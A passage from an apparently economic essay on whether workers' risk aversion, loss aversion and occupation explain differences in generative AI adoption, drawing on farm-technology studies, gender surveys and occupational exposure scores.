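Learning AI guarantees this worker $48,000, so they learn it. Anyone with risk aversion (r) above about 1 would do the same, so caution speeds up adoption in this example.

The result is less clear when learning reduces the risk without removing it. Economists distinguish self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that more risk-averse people choose more self-insurance but not necessarily more self-protection. Suppose a worker in a declining occupation has a 60% chance of losing the $20,000 and can cut it to 49% by spending $2,000 on AI skills. The expected saving of $2,200 exceeds the cost, so a risk-neutral worker learns. A worker with an r of 2 does not, because the certainty equivalent is about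 $35,560 with learning and $35,710 without it. Anyone who pays for the training and still loses the job is left with $28,000, and the cautious worker gives that outcome extra weight.

*Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving* cites a 1999 result by Jullien and colleagues that more risk-averse people do more to reduce the chance of a loss if that chance is below a threshold, which depends on their utility function. For instance, training that costs $1,100 and cuts the chance of the $20,000 loss from 8% to 3% reduces the average loss by only $1,000, but a worker with an r of 2 would still pay for it.

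Caution may also affect how people use AI once they have adopted it. Toney, Lubiani and Okunade (2026), in *Revealing Risk Preferences Through AI Prompting Effort*, treat careful prompting as insurance against an AI's mistakes. A lawyer who drafts a brief with GPT, for example, risks disciplinary action and cannot buy a policy against it. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of mental effort between doing a task unaided, prompting an AI to help with it, and doing a second task without AI. The best division satisfies:

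Cov(U′, f′) = E[U′] × (1 − E[f′])

Here f′ is the extra output from one more unit of prompting, and U′ is how much the person values one more unit of output. E is an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high at the same time. For a risk-neutral person, U′ is constant, so the covariance is zero and E[f′] is 1. This person keeps prompting until another unit of prompting produces as much, on average, as a unit of unaided work. A risk-averse person values extra output most when the AI has done badly. If extra prompting also helps most in those cases, the covariance is positive and E[f′] is below 1, so this person prompts more than a risk-neutral person would.

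Suppose 30 minutes of extra prompting saves two hours of repairs one time in five. The average saving is 24 minutes, so a risk-neutral worker skips the extra prompting, while a risk-averse one may accept an average loss of six minutes to avoid the long repairs. If workers behave this way, the cautious ones who adopt AI could spend more time using it than bolder colleagues, and a survey of hours would count them as heavier users.

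The result is a theorem that Toney and colleagues did not test on data. It compares people who are equally good at prompting, and it may not hold when users accept an AI's output without checking it. It also covers only people who already use AI, so it gives no reason to expect cautious workers to start sooner.

### When caution delays adoption

Small changes to the cheap trial show what it takes for caution to delay adoption.

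| Version of the trial | Average gain | Worth to a worker with an r of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $3,000 or lose $2,000 | $500 | $376 |
| Ten times the stakes: gain $30,000 or lose $20,000 | $5,000 | −$6,364 |
| Original stakes, but the worker counts only the $5,000 left after bills | $500 | −$636 |
| Original stakes, plus a 2% chance of a visible mistake that costs $20,000 | $140 | −$250 |

A risk-neutral worker would accept every version, but a worker with an r of 2 would accept only the original. Workers' finances matter too, because a $2,000 loss comes out of whatever is left after rent and other fixed bills. A worker with little to spare may refuse a trial that a better-paid colleague with the same risk attitude would accept. Low-paid workers could therefore look more cautious than they are.

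In the last row, a 2% chance of a visible mistake replaces part of the chance of an ordinary $2,000 loss. The mistake might be a report with invented sources that reaches a client. Some workers may also be penalized just for using AI.

Caution also matters more when harm is irreversible, because stopping early does not limit it. A worker can stop using a disappointing chatbot after an hour, but that won't retrieve confidential data already typed into it.

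Unknown odds can deter people even when the stakes are small. IFPRI's *To take or not to take, risks in technology adoption* (2014) notes that many new farm technologies perform best only under certain conditions and that farmers generally do not know how their yields will vary. An office worker may know as little about how often an AI tool makes mistakes. The cheap trial pays off on average if its chance of success is above 40%. Someone who thinks the chance could be from 30% to 70%, and who plans for the worst, assumes 30%, expects to lose $500 on average, and refuses.

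But ambiguity can also push people toward AI. In the insurance case, if the chance of losing the job could be anywhere from 2% to 14%, the expected loss at the worst estimate is $2,800, which is more than the $2,000 cost of learning.

How much a worker risks by using AI depends partly on the job. A copywriter can throw away a bad AI draft before anyone sees it, but a nurse who relies on a wrong dosage may harm a patient and lose their license. The same risk attitude could therefore delay adoption in nursing and make no difference in copywriting. In that case, a survey that pooled the two occupations would understate the effect for nurses and overstate it for copywriters.

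## Whether risk attitudes predict AI use

In theory, caution can delay adoption, speed it up or make no difference, depending on what a person has to lose and what they believe about the technology. Testing its effect in practice requires people who do the same work and can all get the same tool, but differ in their attitudes to risk. A study of Chinese cotton farmers comes close to this and is a useful standard for judging research on AI.

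### Cotton farmers who waited

Liu (2013), in *Time to Change What to Sow*, asked why some farmers took about ten years to switch to Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to poison its main pest, the bollworm. The seed cost at most five to ten days of rural wages more than ordinary cotton seed, and it cut production costs by nearly 28% because farmers sprayed less pesticide and did less work. They could try it cheaply on part of their land with almost no new skill, though cotton was their main cash crop. When other researchers asked 72 farmers in Shandong province why they had not planted it in its first year, 70 said the main reason was that they were unsure it worked.

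In 2006 Liu and a research institute in Beijing surveyed 320 farmers in 16 villages and recorded when each had first planted Bt cotton. The earliest had done so in 1993, and by 2004 all of them had. Nearly all the farmers then made 35 choices between pairs of lotteries. Liu played one of these choices for real money, and farmers won about a day's wages on average. From the choices she estimated how each farmer valued a gain or loss of x, and how much weight the farmer gave to a probability p:

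u(x) = x^(1 − σ) for gains, and −λ × (−x)^(1 − σ) for losses

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^α]

σ measures risk aversion, like r in the earlier formula, and λ measures loss aversion. If α is below 1, the farmer treats small chances as bigger than they are. On average, the farmers had a σ of 0.48, a λ of 3.47 and an α of 0.69. With that α, a farmer treats a 10% chance as if it were 17%.

More cautious farmers switched later. At any given time, a farmer with a σ of 1 was about 30% less likely to switch than a similar risk-neutral farmer in the same village. If the risk-neutral farmer had a 20% chance of switching each year, the cautious one would have a 14% chance and typically wait about four and a half years instead of three. A farmer whose loss aversion was one standard deviation above the average was 12% less likely to switch at any given time. Farmers who gave too much weight to small chances switched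 sooner, perhaps because they feared a rare but severe infestation.

Liu explains these results with a model in which the effect of caution depends on belief. Suppose the new seed costs an extra M, and pesticide costs b in a normal year and 2b in a year of severe infestation. The chance of a normal year is q, and the farmer believes that the seed works with probability p. If it fails, the farmer has to spray as much as before. A risk-neutral farmer plants the seed if:

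p × b × (2 − q) > M

For example, suppose the seed costs an extra 100 yuan, spraying costs 400 yuan in a normal year and 800 in a severe one, and one year in ten is severe. The farmer plants the seed when p, their estimate of the chance that it works, is above about 23%. A cautious farmer who expects the seed to fail sees it as an extra expense that could come in the worst year. But a cautious farmer who is sure it works would be replacing an uncertain pesticide bill with a fixed cost of 100 yuan, and should plant it sooner than a bolder neighbor. Since cautious farmers switched later, Liu infers that farmers at first saw the new seed as the riskier choice.

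The farmers all grew the same crop and could buy the same seed, and Liu compared farmers within the same village, so differences in occupation and access probably explain little of the result. A bigger problem is that Liu measured risk attitudes after every farmer had switched, so switching early may have made some farmers richer and more willing to take risks. The result held when she accounted for what households owned in 2001 and when she looked only at the wealthiest third.

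When Liu used a method that assumes less about how the chance of switching changes over time, the link with risk aversion was no longer statistically significant, but the link with loss aversion still was. The evidence that loss aversion delayed the switch is therefore stronger than the evidence for risk aversion. Liu also acknowledges that the farmers did not know the odds that the seed would work, so ambiguity aversion may have played a part.

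Studies of other farmers have had mixed results. In Ethiopia, Knight, Weir and Woldehanna found that risk-averse farmers were less likely to have adopted new inputs and crops. In Peru, Engle-Warnick and colleagues found that neither risk aversion nor ambiguity aversion predicted whether farmers planted modern crop varieties. Liu points out that both studies combined several technologies, some of which may not have been worth adopting.

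### Opinions about AI

In *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues also measured risk attitudes with a lottery question, but their outcome was people's opinion of AI. In November 2023 they asked 3,049 members of an online panel how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 10, that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits for them and their communities.

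Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Euronews and Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reported an 11% gap, which is the difference between these averages, not between shares of people. Both averages are below 5, so neither sex leaned towards agreeing on average.

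Among people who chose the 50% chance of $2,000, men and women rated AI's risks about the same. A clear gap appeared only among those who chose the sure $1,000, where women rated AI as riskier than men did. Women's greater caution can explain part of the overall gap, because more women chose the sure sum, but it cannot so easily explain the gap within that group.

One possible reason is that a single choice measures risk aversion only roughly, so the women who took the sure sum may have been more risk averse than the men who did. Another is that women more often hold clerical and administrative jobs that AI might replace, so the risk they were judging may have been greater.

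The researchers also ran an experiment in which each person read about an employer considering generative AI. They told people the chance that it would create more jobs than it destroyed, which varied from 30% to 100%. Men and women supported the plan about equally at 100%, but at 30% women's average support was 2.63 out of 5 and men's was 2.98. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty."

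However, lowering the odds also makes the average outcome worse. If the employer would add 100 jobs if the plan succeeded and cut 100 if it failed, a 30% chance of success would mean an average loss of 40 jobs, so even a risk-neutral person should support the plan less than if success were certain. Women's support may have fallen further because they are more risk averse, or because they expected to be among those who lost their jobs. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the spread of outcomes while keeping the average the same, for example by comparing a certain gain of 20 jobs with an even chance of gaining 140 or losing 100.

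Familiarity with AI may matter as well. Women were six to seven percentage points more likely than men to say they did not know AI's benefits. People who have hardly used a tool are more likely to give that answer, so low use could cause skepticism as well as result from it.

Magistro told Caltech that these attitudes lead to real differences in who adopts AI. However, someone may oppose an employer's plan and still use ChatGPT to write emails, and the gap in opinion is too small to explain a large gap in use unless opinion and use are very strongly linked. If the chance of using AI fell in a straight line from 100% at a rating of 0 to zero at a rating of 10, the steepest fall possible, the gap of 0.49 in average ratings would produce a gap of only 4.9 percentage points in use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* cites a survey of US households by Aldasoro and colleagues in which 50% of men and 37%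 of women had used generative AI, a gap of 13 points. Opinions could explain more of that gap if AI use dropped sharply above some level of worry.

### Worries about society

*Women Worry, Men Adopt* measures both AI use and perceived risk. It uses a British government survey of 9,172 adults in 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. The researchers, Fabian Stephany and Jedrzej Duszynski, built an index of worry from four yes-or-no items on whether people saw AI as a risk to mental health, the climate, data privacy and the labor market. The average score was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means people named fewer than one of the four risks on average.

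Stephany and Duszynski then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict who used AI every week. They trained separate models for women and men in three age groups, using predictors that included digital literacy, education, occupation and the worry index. Worry ranked second among the predictors for women aged 18 to 35 and fifth for men of the same age. Overall, it accounted for 9% to 20% of feature importance, a measure of how heavily a model relies on each predictor compared with the others.

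Feature importance does not measure the share of variation explained, so the figure of up to 20% does not mean that worry accounts for that much of the difference in AI use. The models were also weak. Given one weekly user and one person who did not use AI weekly, they would have identified the user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Feature importance does not show whether worried people used AI more or less than others.

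Some worried people used AI more. The table shows the share of respondents to the 2024 survey who used generative AI for personal purposes every week.

| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 14.7% | 20.4% |
| See a risk to mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% |
| See a risk to the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| See a risk to data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| See a risk of job losses | 11.9% | 18.7% |

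The gender gap in AI use was 19.5 points among people worried about mental health, compared with 5.7 points overall. Nearly all of the difference arose because men with this worry were much more likely than other men to use AI, while women with it were about as likely as women in general. Perhaps heavy users have seen more of AI's effects on people. Among those worried about the climate, both sexes used AI more than average. The argument that worry discourages women from using AI fits worries about privacy and jobs better, since women with those worries used AI less.

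Men and women who feared job losses both used AI slightly less. Of those who named this risk, 15.0% were weekly users, compared with 17.5% of all respondents. But the item concerned the labor market as a whole, while the use was personal. Workers who fear for their own jobs may have reason to learn AI to protect themselves, and workers who already use it may fear for their jobs after seeing what it can do.

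Among the paper's many small groups, some with little more than 50 people, the widest gap was 45.7 points, between men and women who worry about mental health and also say they understand AI well. The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large, so this one probably overstates the difference. The same group had a gap of 29.6 points in use at work.

Stephany and Duszynski also matched people in the 2023 survey with people of the same sex and similar age, education and occupation in the 2024 survey. Greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with a rise in AI use from 14% to 34% among women aged 18 to 35 and from 22% to 38% among men of that age. Only the women's increase was statistically significant, but the two increases (20 and 16 points) are too similar to show that optimism matters more for women. Better digital literacy was associated with a rise from 18% to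 31% among young women and from 19% to 46% among young men.

The comparison matches different people, so it cannot show that anyone changed their mind and then started using AI. Using AI may also make people optimistic about it, and the researchers do not treat the results as proof of causation.

In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, Russo and colleagues (2025) found that women reported more anxiety about AI than men did, and less knowledge and use of it. The direction of causation is again unclear, since anxiety might keep people away from AI, or unfamiliarity might make them anxious.

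### Unknown odds

People rarely know the odds that an AI tool will harm them, so ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, could matter more than their attitude to known risks. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, an online shopping experiment with 610 people. Participants earned 20 coins for an ordinary basket of products and 35 for one that an AI had personalized, with 50 coins worth a dollar. They then bought an item from a pricing algorithm, usually making a profit of 50 coins. But the AI needed personal data, and if the data leaked, the algorithm charged 30 coins more.

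Half of the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In each half, some people risked no leak, and a lottery with the same odds decided whether they paid the extra 30 coins for using the AI. The money at stake was the same in both versions, so any difference in behavior would come from how people felt about the leak itself. Of the people who risked a leak, some shared facts such as their age and income, and others shared their preferences, including their attitude to risk.

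When people knew the odds, about half of them used the AI, whether they risked a data leak or faced only the lottery. When they did not know the odds, 56% used it if they faced only the lottery, 42% if their preferences might leak and 34% if their personal details might leak.

Unknown odds alone did not put people off, since those who faced the lottery used the AI at least as often as people who knew the odds. Erlei and colleagues conclude that ordinary ambiguity aversion cannot explain the pattern. They suggest that people who do not know the odds tend to fear the worst, and that a leak also feels like a betrayal. In their model, c is how much a person dislikes the prospect of a leak, measured in coins, and p is the chance that the person gives it. The person uses the AI if:

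c < 15 − 30p

If p is 30%, the dislike must be worth at least 6 coins to put someone off, but if p is 50%, any dislike is enough. The same feeling about privacy could therefore have no visible effect when people know the odds and a large effect when they expect the worst.

The contrast between known and unknown odds is less certain than it looks, because each of the six groups had only about 100 people. The drop from about 50% to 42% when preferences might leak could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 34% when personal details might leak is less likely to be.

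Even with known odds, half of the participants turned down an AI that would have earned them 6 coins (12 cents) more on average. Erlei and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but the possible price rise was only 60 cents. Turning the AI down would take a relative risk aversion of nearly 4 if people considered only that round's coins, and about 13 if they also counted their $3.25 participation fee. Loss aversion is a more likely reason, as it is for other small gambles.

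Fairness is another possibility, since people often reject lopsided offers even when it costs them money. Anyone who would refuse to buy at the higher price would lose the whole 50-coin profit after a leak. For that person, both baskets lead to 70 coins on average, so even slight risk aversion would make them turn the AI down.

People who used the AI still worried about it. The researchers offered a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone could avoid the danger by choosing the ordinary basket, which paid 15 coins less. Yet people who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins for it on average, compared with 13.6 among those who had not. People whose data had leaked in the first round were far more likely to use the AI in the second, but only people who had chosen the AI could have their data leaked, so the comparison partly reflects who liked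 the AI to begin with.

These results concern shopping and small sums, but a worker who puts a client's data into a chatbot may risk their job. They also show how groups respond to different conditions, so they don't establish whether people who dislike gambles use AI less.

### How much caution could matter

Liu's estimates allow a rough guess at the effect of risk aversion on AI use. Suppose 45% of men use AI at work, and the only difference between men and women is that women's relative risk aversion is 0.1 higher, about the gap the standard model gave for the children in Sichuan. If risk aversion slowed AI adoption as much as it slowed Bt cotton adoption, 43.8% of women would use AI, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. If women's risk aversion were 0.5 higher instead, the gap would be 5.7 points. The comparison is loose, because Liu used a different formula for risk aversion and a chatbot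 is cheaper to try than a new crop.

Risk aversion could still strongly affect whether an individual uses AI. On the same assumptions, if 45% of risk-neutral people used AI, only 34% of people with a relative risk aversion of 1 would. A survey with about 310 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, though it would need more if it measured risk attitude with a noisy lottery task. Detecting the 1.2-point gap between women and men would take about 27,000 of each.

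A survey of a few thousand workers could therefore test whether caution affects AI use, provided it asked about education, occupation, attitudes to gambles and what employers allow. Stephany and Duszynski accounted for the first two but not the others. The survey would need to record risk attitudes before workers start using AI, which Liu could not do with the farmers who adopted the seed. It should also ask how well workers expect AI to perform, because a cautious worker who trusts it may adopt it sooner than a bold one who trusts it equally.

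## How much occupation explains

Every farmer in Liu's study grew cotton, so Liu could look for an effect of caution without having to account for differences in occupation. Studies of AI use at work have to separate the two effects, because workers do very different jobs. Economists have measured the effect of occupation by predicting which occupations AI could help and by asking workers what they use it for.

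### How exposure scores work

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation involves. Eloundou and colleagues count the tasks on which a language model could at least double productivity, and they published three versions of their score. The α version counts only tasks where the model alone could do this. The ζ version adds tasks that would also need software built around the model, and the β version counts those extra tasks at half weight.

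Other scores do not rate tasks one by one. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, linked ten common AI applications to 52 human abilities and scored each occupation by how much it relies on the abilities AI can reproduce. Webb (2020) compared job tasks with patents. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored how suitable each occupation's work was for machine learning, several years before ChatGPT.

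Golo Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* measures occupations' exposure to AI with a score based on an OECD survey in which adults report how often they do various tasks at work. Language models rated each task for exposure, and Henseke and colleagues combined the ratings with the reported frequencies to score each worker's job. An occupation's score is the share of its workers whose jobs are in the most exposed fifth. Computing professionals score highest, and refuse workers and food preparation assistants score near the bottom.

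These ratings vary with the language model that produces them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, according to *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the three economists. Switching models also changed one estimated effect of AI on counties from significantly negative to slightly positive.

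### Predictions and actual use

Bick and colleagues compared exposure scores with what workers reported in four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026. Nearly 14,000 workers typed in their job titles, which the survey matched to detailed occupations. Each worker then saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to O*NET, and ticked the ones they did. People who used generative AI for their job also ticked the tasks it regularly helped with. Occupations ranked similarly from round to round, with correlations of about 0.8, so most of the differences between them are not random error.

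The table shows how much of the variation in adoption across occupations each score explains.

| Exposure score | What it measures | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suitability for machine learning | 0.6% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | Tasks a language model could speed up by itself | 4.5% |
| Webb | Overlap between tasks and patents | 22.8% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | The same tasks as α, plus half of those that need extra software | 40.2% |
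| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | The same tasks as α, plus all of those that need extra software | 49.6% |
| Felten and colleagues | Reliance on abilities AI can reproduce | 52.9% |

The 5% to 53% range in Bick and colleagues' summary leaves out the 2018 score, which explains almost none of the variation. Even the best score leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. *Who Adopts AI?* also reports that common exposure scores differ substantially in how well they predict adoption. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers, AI use was higher in occupations that scored higher on an index like Felten's.

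Some researchers use records of chatbot conversations instead of surveys. They sort each conversation into an O*NET task and treat the most common tasks as the ones AI does most. But a task's share of conversations depends on how many people do the task, what share of them use AI for it, and how many conversations it takes each time. Conversations also rarely reveal the user's occupation. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tidy up a brief, the classifier may record editing instead of legal drafting. Over 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. The mix of tasks in the survey correlated at only 0.10 to 0.34 with the mix in records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The records also leave out people who do not use AI, so they cannot show why some workers don't use it.

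### Jobs the scores get wrong

Bick and colleagues used the ζ score to predict each occupation's adoption rate and listed the jobs where the prediction was furthest out.

| Occupation | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
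| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Many of the jobs with less AI adoption than predicted are clerical. The economists suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills or less to gain from working faster, and that fixed procedures and confidential records may keep AI out. They also suggest that executives, analysts and others who use AI more than predicted have more freedom in how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not measure any of them.

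Some of the errors come from the method. Four occupations share the highest prediction in the list, 61%, so this seems to be the most the formula can predict for any job. It would therefore underestimate adoption among security analysts whatever their reasons for using AI. The economists also included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and with a sample that small, an adoption rate of 60% could easily be off by 20 points. The figure for construction equipment operators may be partly due to chance.

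Another reason for the mismatch, according to *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026), is that AI may be able to do a task but not be worth using for it. Suppose a tool saves half an hour a day for both a receptionist paid $20 an hour and a lawyer paid $120 an hour, and that licenses, training and checking cost $15 a day in either job. The two jobs are equally exposed, but the tool saves $10 of the receptionist's time and $60 of the lawyer's, so only the lawyer gains by using it. The paper calls this comparative advantage, and its index weighs AI's productivity and cost against the worker's productivity and wage.

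In a representative survey of German employees, this index accounted for almost 60% of the variation in adoption across occupations, compared with 14% for a model that used exposure alone. The two gave substantially different results for about 30% of workers. However, the economists estimated the cost of using AI for each task from how often workers used it, so the index already contains some information about the adoption it explains. The 60% therefore probably overstates how well it would predict adoption elsewhere. The estimated costs would also include anything else that holds people back from using AI for a task, such as an employer's ban or widespread caution among workers who do that task.

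### Differences between people in the same job

Bick and colleagues found that a worker's detailed occupation explains 17.6% of the variation in who uses AI, so even a perfect score for occupations would miss most of the differences between individuals. The ζ score explains 8.1% and Felten's score 8.6%. These figures fit the results for occupations, because a score that captures half of the differences between occupations should explain about half of 17.6%.

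Occupation explains 17.6% of the variation in AI use, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.42. Two self-ratings of risk attitude have an average correlation of 0.41, so a self-rating would have to predict AI use about as well as it predicts another self-rating to explain as much as occupation does.

Bick and colleagues then looked at whether each worker used AI for each task, which gave them 55,634 pairs of workers and tasks. The task explained 11.2% of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raised the figure to 12.7%. When the economists instead added a separate term for each person, known as an individual fixed effect, it rose to 44.0%. (All these figures are adjusted R², which makes a deduction for the number of terms, because thousands of extra terms would otherwise improve the fit by chance.)

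The individual term measures how much more or less a person uses AI than other people who do the same tasks. Its large effect means that people tend to be consistent across their tasks in whether they use AI or avoid it.

The term that raises the figure from 11% to 44% captures everything that is the same for all of a person's tasks, including their occupation, employer, manager, software, training, skills, beliefs, past experience and even a habit of ticking many boxes in surveys. The jump therefore does not isolate the effect of personality, or of risk attitude in particular. The consistency is also only across tasks in one survey, so it does not show that people remain heavy or light users for years.

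Employer bans alone could produce a similar figure. Suppose all workers had the same risk attitude, but half were banned from using AI and the rest used it for 60% of their tasks, chosen at random. Individual terms would then explain 43% of the variation in AI use by task, because they would separate workers with a ban from those without one. The 44% is therefore a generous upper limit on how much of the variation risk attitude could explain, and it does not show that risk attitude explains any.

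### Learning from experience

Past experience is one part of the individual term that Bick and colleagues could test. In their model, a worker uses AI for a task when the gain in productivity, g, exceeds the cost of adopting it, so the adoption rate for a task is the share of the people doing it whose cost is below the gain:

a = F(g)

Here F is the distribution of adoption costs among those people. Two tasks with the same gain can have different adoption rates if one has higher costs, which is why exposure alone predicts adoption poorly. To include learning, the economists let experience lower the personal part of the cost, ξ:

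ξ = ξ₀ − θ × E

ξ₀ is the worker's initial cost, E is their experience with AI, and θ is how much experience helps. Imagine that AI would raise a worker's productivity by 50% on reports and 30% on scheduling, and that in the same units the worker's cost is 40% for either task. The worker uses AI for reports only. If experience then lowers the cost to 25%, it becomes worth using for scheduling as well. A more cautious colleague whose cost starts at 55% would never begin, and so would never learn. A modest difference in caution could in this way grow into a larger difference in use, and so could a modest difference in access.

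Bick and colleagues tested for learning in three ways. They first compared current users who had been using AI six months earlier with those who had not. The more experienced group used AI for 0.43 more tasks, about 9% of the 4.7 tasks the average worker does. The comparison controlled for occupation, age and sex, but people keen on AI probably started earlier and would use it for more tasks anyway.

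The economists next tested whether using AI for some tasks makes a worker more likely to use it for another. Simply comparing workers who use AI for more or fewer tasks has the same problem, because enthusiasts use it for everything. The economists therefore used an instrument, a factor that affects how much AI a worker uses but should not reflect the worker's own enthusiasm. Their instrument was how often other people use AI for that worker's tasks. Suppose two office managers both handle scheduling, but one also analyzes data while the other greets visitors. The first is more likely to pick up AI, since many people use it for data analysis. If that manager then also uses it more for scheduling, the skill may have carried over.

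Among workers in the same broad occupation, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI raised the chance of using it for the remaining task by 5.5 points. Among workers in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell to 1.3 points and was too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a large one. People in the same detailed occupation do similar tasks, so the instrument varies little among them.

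The last test used the same approach to see whether using AI at work leads people to use it elsewhere. Workers whose tasks led them to use AI at work were an estimated 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work. An employer's software license is unlikely to explain that directly, so this is better evidence that something about the person changes. But both tests with the instrument assume that people who like technology do not choose tasks that suit AI, and someone who enjoys new software may well volunteer for data analysis.

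If learning accounts for part of the individual term, some of today's consistent differences between people come from who happened to start first. A worker may have started early because they were bold, or because AI was obviously useful for a task in their job.

### Education and influence at work

Researchers can use European data to test whether freedom at work helps explain who uses AI. Henseke used a 2024 face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Only 12% used AI at work, but the share ranged from 1.5% in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

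Henseke found that, after controlling for age, sex and country, adoption was 10.1 points higher for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. The difference fell to 6.6 points when Henseke also controlled for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points when employment status, workplace size and industry were added. About half of the apparent effect of exposure therefore reflects who does the exposed jobs and where they work.

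Henseke then compared employees within the same occupation to see what makes people act on their exposure. With all the factors in the model together, three stood out besides sex:

- Education. The lead of graduates over other workers in the same occupation was 2.7 points greater in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.
- Abstract work, such as solving problems and making difficult decisions. Each standard deviation of it added 1.9 points in the same way.
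- Influence over the organization, meaning that managers consult employees about objectives and involve them in improving how work gets done. Each standard deviation added 1.6 points.

Control over the order, method and pace of one's own tasks predicted AI use when Henseke tested it alone, but not once the model included the other factors. Influence over wider decisions seems to matter more, which supports only part of Bick and colleagues' suggestion about freedom at work. Influence also did not explain differences between countries, where the strongest predictor was the share of workers who use a computer nearly all the time.

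Education matters within occupations elsewhere too. Suh and Oh held occupation, industry and firm size fixed and found that Korean workers with a four-year degree were 12.8 percentage points more likely to use AI than those with only a high school diploma. Workers in their twenties were 31.6 points more likely to use it than those in their fifties. Income made no clear difference once the other factors were included, so the higher use among well-paid Koreans seems to come from their education, age and jobs. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees for *Low Barriers, High Stakes* and also found that skilled workers were much more likely to use AI.

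Temperament may still matter. Suh and Oh found that more motivated workers used AI more, even with occupation held fixed. Henseke acknowledges that workers with traits the survey did not record may end up in jobs that give them more influence. If boldness is one of these traits, some of its effect would appear in the results as an effect of influence.

### When caution shapes the choice of job

Risk attitudes may also affect which occupation people enter, which is the most serious objection to comparing workers within occupations. Schneider and Sutter's more risk-averse pupils, for example, were less keen on insecure careers. If risk-averse people choose jobs that have little use for AI, comparisons within occupations miss part of the effect of risk aversion on adoption. Bick and colleagues think people's choice of occupation probably does depend on traits that affect whether they adopt AI.

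A hypothetical economy shows how much this could hide. Its only jobs are in software and care, and 60% of bold people and 40% of cautious people work in software.

| Group | AI use in software | AI use in care | AI use overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Cautious | 76% | 16% | 40% |

The gap is 16 points overall but 4 points within each occupation. A study that held occupation fixed would report the 4 points and leave out the 12 that come from the choice of job.

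Those 12 points are an effect of caution only if caution led people to choose care work. A wealthy upbringing might make people bolder and also help them get into software, in which case caution would not be the cause. The job could also have affected how cautious people are, since well-paid workers with savings can afford to take more risks.

The survey results suggest a rough limit on this route. Suppose that occupation accounts for 10% of the variation in risk attitude, as well as 17.6% of the variation in AI use. If the occupations with the boldest workers were also those with the most AI use, in exact proportion, the correlation between risk attitude and AI use that runs through occupation would be:

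√(0.10 × 0.176) ≈ 0.13

With 45% of workers using AI, a worker whose willingness to take risks is one standard deviation above average would be about 7 percentage points more likely to use it. The gap in risk attitude between women and men, about 0.36 standard deviations, would produce a difference in AI use of about 2.4 points. The real match is surely looser, so the true effect is smaller unless occupation accounts for more than 10% of the variation in risk attitude.

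Holding occupation fixed can also distort the comparison. Cautious people who enter an insecure field such as tech startups may be unusually interested in technology, and therefore keen to use AI. Comparing them with bolder colleagues, many of whom were drawn by the risk, would then understate how much caution discourages AI use.

The right comparison therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Workers to compare |
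|---|---|
| How far apart are cautious and bold people in AI use, for any reason? | Everyone, whatever their job |
| Does caution delay people who do the same kind of work? | People in the same detailed occupation, with similar tasks |
| Does caution delay people who are free to use AI? | People in the same occupation under the same employer's rules |
| How much does caution affect AI use in total, including through the choice of job? | People whose risk attitude and background researchers recorded before they chose a job |

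The claim that workers fall behind because they are wary of AI is about people who could use it in their current job. Testing it therefore requires comparing workers in the same occupation and under similar rules. A nurse who chose the job for its security years before ChatGPT existed is not waiting to see whether AI proves useful, and encouraging that nurse to take more risks would not create more uses for AI on the ward. To measure the total effect of risk attitudes, including their effect on choice of occupation, researchers would have to follow people like Schneider and Sutter's pupils from school into work.

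## What employers allow, provide and encourage

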